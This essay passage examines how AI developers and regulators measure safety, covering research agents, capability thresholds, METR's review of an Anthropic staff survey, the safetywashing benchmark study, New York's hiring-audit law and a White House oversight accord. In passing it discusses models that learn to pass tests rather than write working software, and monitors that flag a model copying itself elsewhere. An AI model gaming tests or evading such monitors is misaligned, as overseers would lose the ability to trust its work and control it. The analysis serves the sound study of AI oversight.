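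Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a more dangerous outcome, in which even agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone could produce convincing research with serious errors that nobody notices, and developers might then release an unsafe system. Experts easily saw what was wrong with the two rejected papers, but they might have missed the same mistakes in a more convincing paper.

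### Will checkable work draw effort from the rest?

Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the computers it used to train models. If a laboratory can trust agents only on work that a program can score, that work becomes much cheaper than other research.

As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the effect on work that is hard to measure depends on whether it competes with measurable work. A laboratory that has to show quick progress might spend more on agents and less on people who think about problems that have no benchmark. Or it could give the measurable work to agents and free its staff for everything else. Chen and colleagues favour a similar division, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

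Scientific publishing could face a similar shift. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, modelled a researcher who divides her effort between doing sound work and making a paper look good. Looking good pays off only if reviewers don't check the work properly. Let *e* be the share of her effort that goes into sound work and *q* the chance of a proper check. With invented numbers, her payoff might be

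2*e* − *e*² + 2(1 − *q*)(1 − *e*).

This is highest when *e* equals *q*. If reviewers can properly check 500 papers a year and receive 1,000, she puts half of her effort into sound work. If AI makes papers easier to write and reviewers receive 2,000, she puts in a quarter of it. You et al. therefore want AI tools to check the evidence in papers, which would raise *q*, instead of imitating reviewers' scores.

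The model shows that such a shift would be rational under its assumptions, but not that one has happened. The two studies of AI researchers didn't measure whether one has, but they are evidence that agents do better with a score to raise, which gives laboratories a reason to shift effort towards measurable work. Chen and colleagues add that new or rare faults may have no benchmark, which leaves agents with no score to improve. They also worry that alignment work could fall behind work on making AI more capable, where feedback is easier to get.

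Yin and colleagues found that training their model on checkable mathematics also made it better at conversation, which is slight evidence to the contrary. But that result concerns what one model learns, and a laboratory's staff could still neglect conceptual work. To check, a laboratory could record how many hours its staff spend on conceptual and on checkable work before and after it adopts agents, and compare those hours with the hours at a laboratory that adopts agents later.

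### Where the comparison with institutions fails

A government's waiting-time target could displace a hospital's earlier goal of caring for patients, but an AI model may have had no earlier goal to displace. Yin and colleagues' main experiments started with base models, which developers have not yet turned into assistants. If a base model learns to pass tests instead of writing good software, it has learned something its developer didn't want, but it hasn't abandoned an aim of its own. A new reward could undo earlier training in other models, such as those in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which had already learned from human demonstrations.

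The developer does have an earlier goal, such as producing software that works, so goal substitution can still describe a developer that starts to care more about the share of tests passed. The developer also faces demands for justification, for instance from customers who compare benchmark scores, whereas a model in training does not.

Researchers also learn less from taking away a model's reward than from taking away a person's. When Wells Fargo abolished its sales goals, staff who had only been gaming them could stop. A model keeps its habits when training ends, because training has changed the model. If we tested for surrogation, or mistaking the measure for the goal, by checking whether behavior persists without the reward, almost every trained model would seem to show it. Unlike a hospital, however, a model can be copied exactly, so researchers can train each copy with a different reward,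 as Yin and colleagues did.

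## Developers accounting for AI safety to outsiders, 2023 to 2026

Customers, governments and the public want to know whether a developer's AI systems are safe, but they can't observe safety directly. If a model has never helped anyone to build a weapon, it may be unable to, or nobody may have asked it skilfully enough. A long record without disasters is weak evidence too, because each new model can do things that the last one couldn't. Developers therefore offer outsiders other things to judge:

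- A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer promises stronger precautions. Anthropic published the first policy built on such thresholds in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within a year.
- A system card accompanies a new model and reports its test results.
- A risk report covers all of a developer's models and estimates the overall danger.
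- A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 is 193 pages long. Few readers could assess its pages on viral proteins, but anyone can understand its conclusion that "overall alignment risk" is very low.

Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. A simple one for an AI model might argue that a disaster would require the model to carry out a certain attack alone, that a set of tests covers the easiest steps of that attack, and that the model fails those tests even when experts try hard to help it. An outsider who doubts the conclusion can say which of these claims they think is wrong.

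Producing a safety case can become an end in itself. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire risks. The people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

### What a threshold measures

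One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI systems that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 had not crossed this threshold because it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress, and because the model was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones.

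Anthropic can measure only part of the doubling, even though it sounds objective. Once someone has chosen the tests, the company can track how quickly its models' scores rise. Someone must then judge how long a faster pace has to last to count as sustained, and how much of the increase AI caused.

Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and now gain 20, but the company has also bought more chips. If it thinks the chips alone would have raised the pace to 14 points, it would conclude that AI has multiplied progress by about 1.4 (20 ÷ 14). If it thinks research has become harder and the pace would have fallen to 9 points without AI, it would conclude that AI has multiplied progress by about 2.2 (20 ÷ 9). The company has crossed the threshold only on the second estimate, although the measured gains are the same in both cases.

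Deciding whether a model could replace researchers takes even more judgement. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined how Anthropic had answered this question for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model did so well on most of the company's tests of autonomous work that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule much out, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

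The survey's 16 participants rated how likely it was that Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest rating was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so a participant who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. Five initially chose a higher rating. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but pointed out that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result.

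METR also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously without replacing researchers. If AI systems ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction, progress could become much faster.

Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original risk report. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi likewise thought that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process was breaking down.

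Anthropic may have chosen the survey simply because it was quick, so the survey doesn't prove goal substitution. But an answer option that covers everything from 0 to 50% is better suited to recording that a model hasn't crossed a threshold than to finding out how close it is. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, surveying more people and using more neutral wording.

### When judgement overrules the scores

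Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be weaker than Claude Mythos 5 at biological work, even though Opus 5 did about as well on automated biology tests, and sometimes slightly better. In one trial, each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Both runs of Opus 5 got stuck checking their own work. One abandoned part of the goal and delivered 17 unranked designs, and the other delivered nothing.

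An evaluator who looked only at the test scores would have missed this weakness. But Anthropic made only three runs, used an early version of Opus 5, and reached a conclusion that suited it. It also skipped trials with human experts because, it said, Opus 5 was no more capable than Mythos 5.

Anthropic handled another threshold more cautiously. It couldn't say with full confidence whether Opus 5 would significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so it treated the model as if it would and applied the corresponding protections. A developer that has already taken precautions has much less to gain from a reassuring test result. Anthropic's judgements can also become less reassuring, as when it cited "increased uncertainty" in a September 2026 system card after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

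### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

System cards also report scores for honesty, bias and other safety properties. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested whether benchmarks like these measure anything beyond general ability. If they don't, a company can train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

The method has three steps:

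1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. Combine them into one ability score. Ren and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores on which the models differ most. It captured about 71% of the variation between the models.
3. Compare the models' order on that score with their order on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 100% if the two orders match, −100% if one reverses the other, and about zero if they are unrelated.

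In every case, a higher safety score means a safer result.

| Safety benchmark | Property tested | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that elicit harmful answers | −31% |
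| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

The average correlation between ability tests was 67.5%. ETHICS therefore ranked models much as another ability test would have. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general ability.

The scoring formula can matter as much as the questions. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Suppose model A is right on 60% of questions and always 60% confident, while model B is right on 95% and always 80% confident. A is perfectly calibrated and B is underconfident by 15 points. But B has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.07 against A's 0.24, because that score reflects knowledge as well as calibration. In the study, rankings by Brier score correlated with accuracy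 at 95.5%, whereas a measure of calibration alone correlated at 20%.

When a benchmark has a high correlation, a rising score is poor evidence that anyone's safety work succeeded. The benchmark can still be useful, since a model that knows more medicine may well give safer advice. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, because random scores would have one too. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the paper, had also helped create several of the benchmarks. Some of these came out well, but ETHICS did not.

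The study's models date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may have changed. Anthropic's results for Opus 5 suggest that ability and safety can still diverge. The model was more accurate than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but invented facts slightly more often. It also did better than any earlier Claude model on Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour, although it was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. One developer's comparisons of a few of its own models are much weaker evidence than a repeat of the 2024 study would be.

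### New York's hiring law

The best-documented duty to audit AI concerns software that screens job applicants. New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use such software unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the previous year. Employers must also tell candidates about the tool and post a summary of the audit results online. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023.

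The audit reports an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.76. American employers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.76 and keep using the tool.

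The ratio is easy to read but covers only part of what makes hiring fair. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 but be useless for finding good staff. A tool could also score well while rejecting older or disabled applicants, because the audit doesn't cover age or disability. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

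For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for the required documents as a keen applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

These numbers don't show that 95% of employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. When the researchers wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said it didn't. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, an employer can properly say it isn't covered if human managers play the predominant part in the decision, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Other employers may have used no such tool, been waiting for an auditor, emailed the notice to applicants or posted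 the report where the students didn't find it.

But some employers were probably hiding bad results. Of 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8, yet people in the auditing industry told researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer that doesn't publish faces a fine of at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Publishing a bad result could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

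Selective publication can make a measure misleading even if every published figure is correct. Suppose auditors examine 100 tools and half pass the 0.8 mark. If employers publish 20 of the passing results and one of the failing results, about 95% of the results an applicant can find are passing.

Low compliance is therefore poor evidence of goal substitution, because an employer that ignores the law isn't pursuing a good impact ratio in place of fair hiring. An employer would be substituting goals if, for example, it adjusted its software to reach a ratio of 0.8 and then stopped asking whether it treated people fairly. To detect this, researchers would need to follow the applicants, or compare hiring in New York with hiring by the same firms elsewhere. At least one company told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs because of the law, but nobody checked whether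 its hiring became fairer.

More audits have appeared since. Metaxa and co-authors (2025) found 116 by November 2024, though they had great difficulty locating the audits and extracting their data.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) did little to check the audits that companies published under the city's AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review that the state comptroller published in December 2025. The DCWP had examined 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also called the city's hotline to ask about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The DCWP agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations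 of their tools.

### Who sees the evidence

New York's law relies on public transparency, since job seekers are meant to read the audits and decide where to apply. METR's review of Anthropic relied mainly on expert transparency. METR's staff saw unpublished material, including the survey questions and details of Anthropic's internal monitoring, could discuss it with the company, and then published their criticisms. METR expected Anthropic to correct its claim about the survey, and dropped that criticism from an updated review.

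The pilot's terms allowed Anthropic to veto the review, although it removed nothing. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive information. Until then, a reader who sees no critical review of a developer can't be sure whether the reviewers found no problems or the developer blocked publication.

In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the signatories came from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each company promised four layers of oversight:

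- controls that monitor its models during training and use
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or single testing method. The auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Power called this the control of control. If a developer sets its alarm to ring only when a model copies itself to another computer, an auditor could confirm that the alarm works without asking whether the alarm should also ring for smaller breaches.

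The companies were still working out the details in December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that the administration's AI task force had met with the companies. According to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, the White House said the companies would set minimum oversight standards by 31 January 2027 and hire an external auditor.

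| Arrangement | Who sees the underlying evidence | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards and risk reports | Mostly the developer | Test results and the developer's conclusions |
| METR's review | METR's experts, in part | METR's criticisms, unless Anthropic vetoes them |
| New York's hiring law | The auditor, the employer and sometimes the software vendor | A summary of impact ratios, if the employer posts it |
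| White House accord | The internal team, the auditor and a board committee | Nothing that the accord guarantees |

Expert transparency depends on whether the experts are free to report bad news. For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 people in AI-related roles in Ireland and the UK. Ten said they had to take other companies' compliance on blind faith, and two described financial pressure on auditors to approve it. The sample is small and didn't focus on developers of the most advanced models.

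In Gujarat, India, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. Esther Duflo and co-authors tested a remedy in a study published in 2013. They assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

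The Gujarat study is unusually strong evidence that auditing can change conduct as well as paperwork, because the researchers chose the factories at random and measured the pollution themselves. A similar fund could pay for audits of AI developers. But the researchers could take a second reading from the chimney, and nobody has an equally direct way to measure whether an AI model is safe.

### Do public ratings change conduct?

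Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. Much of the rise came from reports that developers submitted to the researchers for the second round, in which each developer disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. So being scored probably made developers disclose more.

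The average fell to 40 in 2025, although the researchers had changed some indicators and added companies. An index of disclosure doesn't measure whether developers became more careful, because a company can gain a point by describing its safety tests without changing them.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades AI companies' safety practices in its AI Safety Index. OpenAI's grade rose from D+ in December 2024 to C in July 2025. But the graders rely heavily on what companies publish or tell them, so a grade may rise because a company wrote a new policy document, changed its practices or was graded differently.

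Neither index is good evidence that ratings have made developers safer. Law schools changed their admissions and spending because applicants chose schools by rank. If customers choose AI models mainly by price and ability, a developer with a poor safety grade will lose little business. To detect a change in conduct, researchers could ask developers for data on a practice that the index doesn't score, such as how long they test a model before staff start using it, and see whether it improves after a bad grade.

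### Fixed duties or expert judgement?

A regulator can enforce a deadline for publishing an audit, but it can't easily fine a company for judging a risk "very low" when an expert would have said "low". Fixed requirements also let others check the regulator. The comptroller's staff could compare the 32 New York audits with the rules and show that the DCWP had missed problems. They would have had much less to compare if the law had only required employers to be satisfied that their tools were fair.

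Judgement adapts to new models better than fixed tests or checklists do. A law written around Anthropic's older tests of autonomous work would now give regulators little information, because the company's models have become too capable for those tests. Anyone relying only on fixed biology tests would have rated Opus 5 about level with Mythos 5 and missed Opus 5's failure to finish a long project. METR's experts found faults in the survey that a standard checklist would probably not have included.

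California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. The threat of a fine makes developers' promises more credible. But because developers write the frameworks themselves, it also gives them a reason to make vaguer promises. A promise to "consider all relevant evidence" is much harder to break than a promise to stop if AI doubles the company's pace of research.

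The law could instead specify the steps that outsiders can check, and leave the assessment of danger to experts. It could require developers to admit an auditor they hadn't chosen, answer the auditor's questions by a deadline and publish the conclusions with only sensitive details removed. A court wouldn't need to understand virology to decide whether a company had done these things. The auditor could still be wrong about the danger, but the developer could no longer choose a more agreeable auditor or withhold an unfavorable report.
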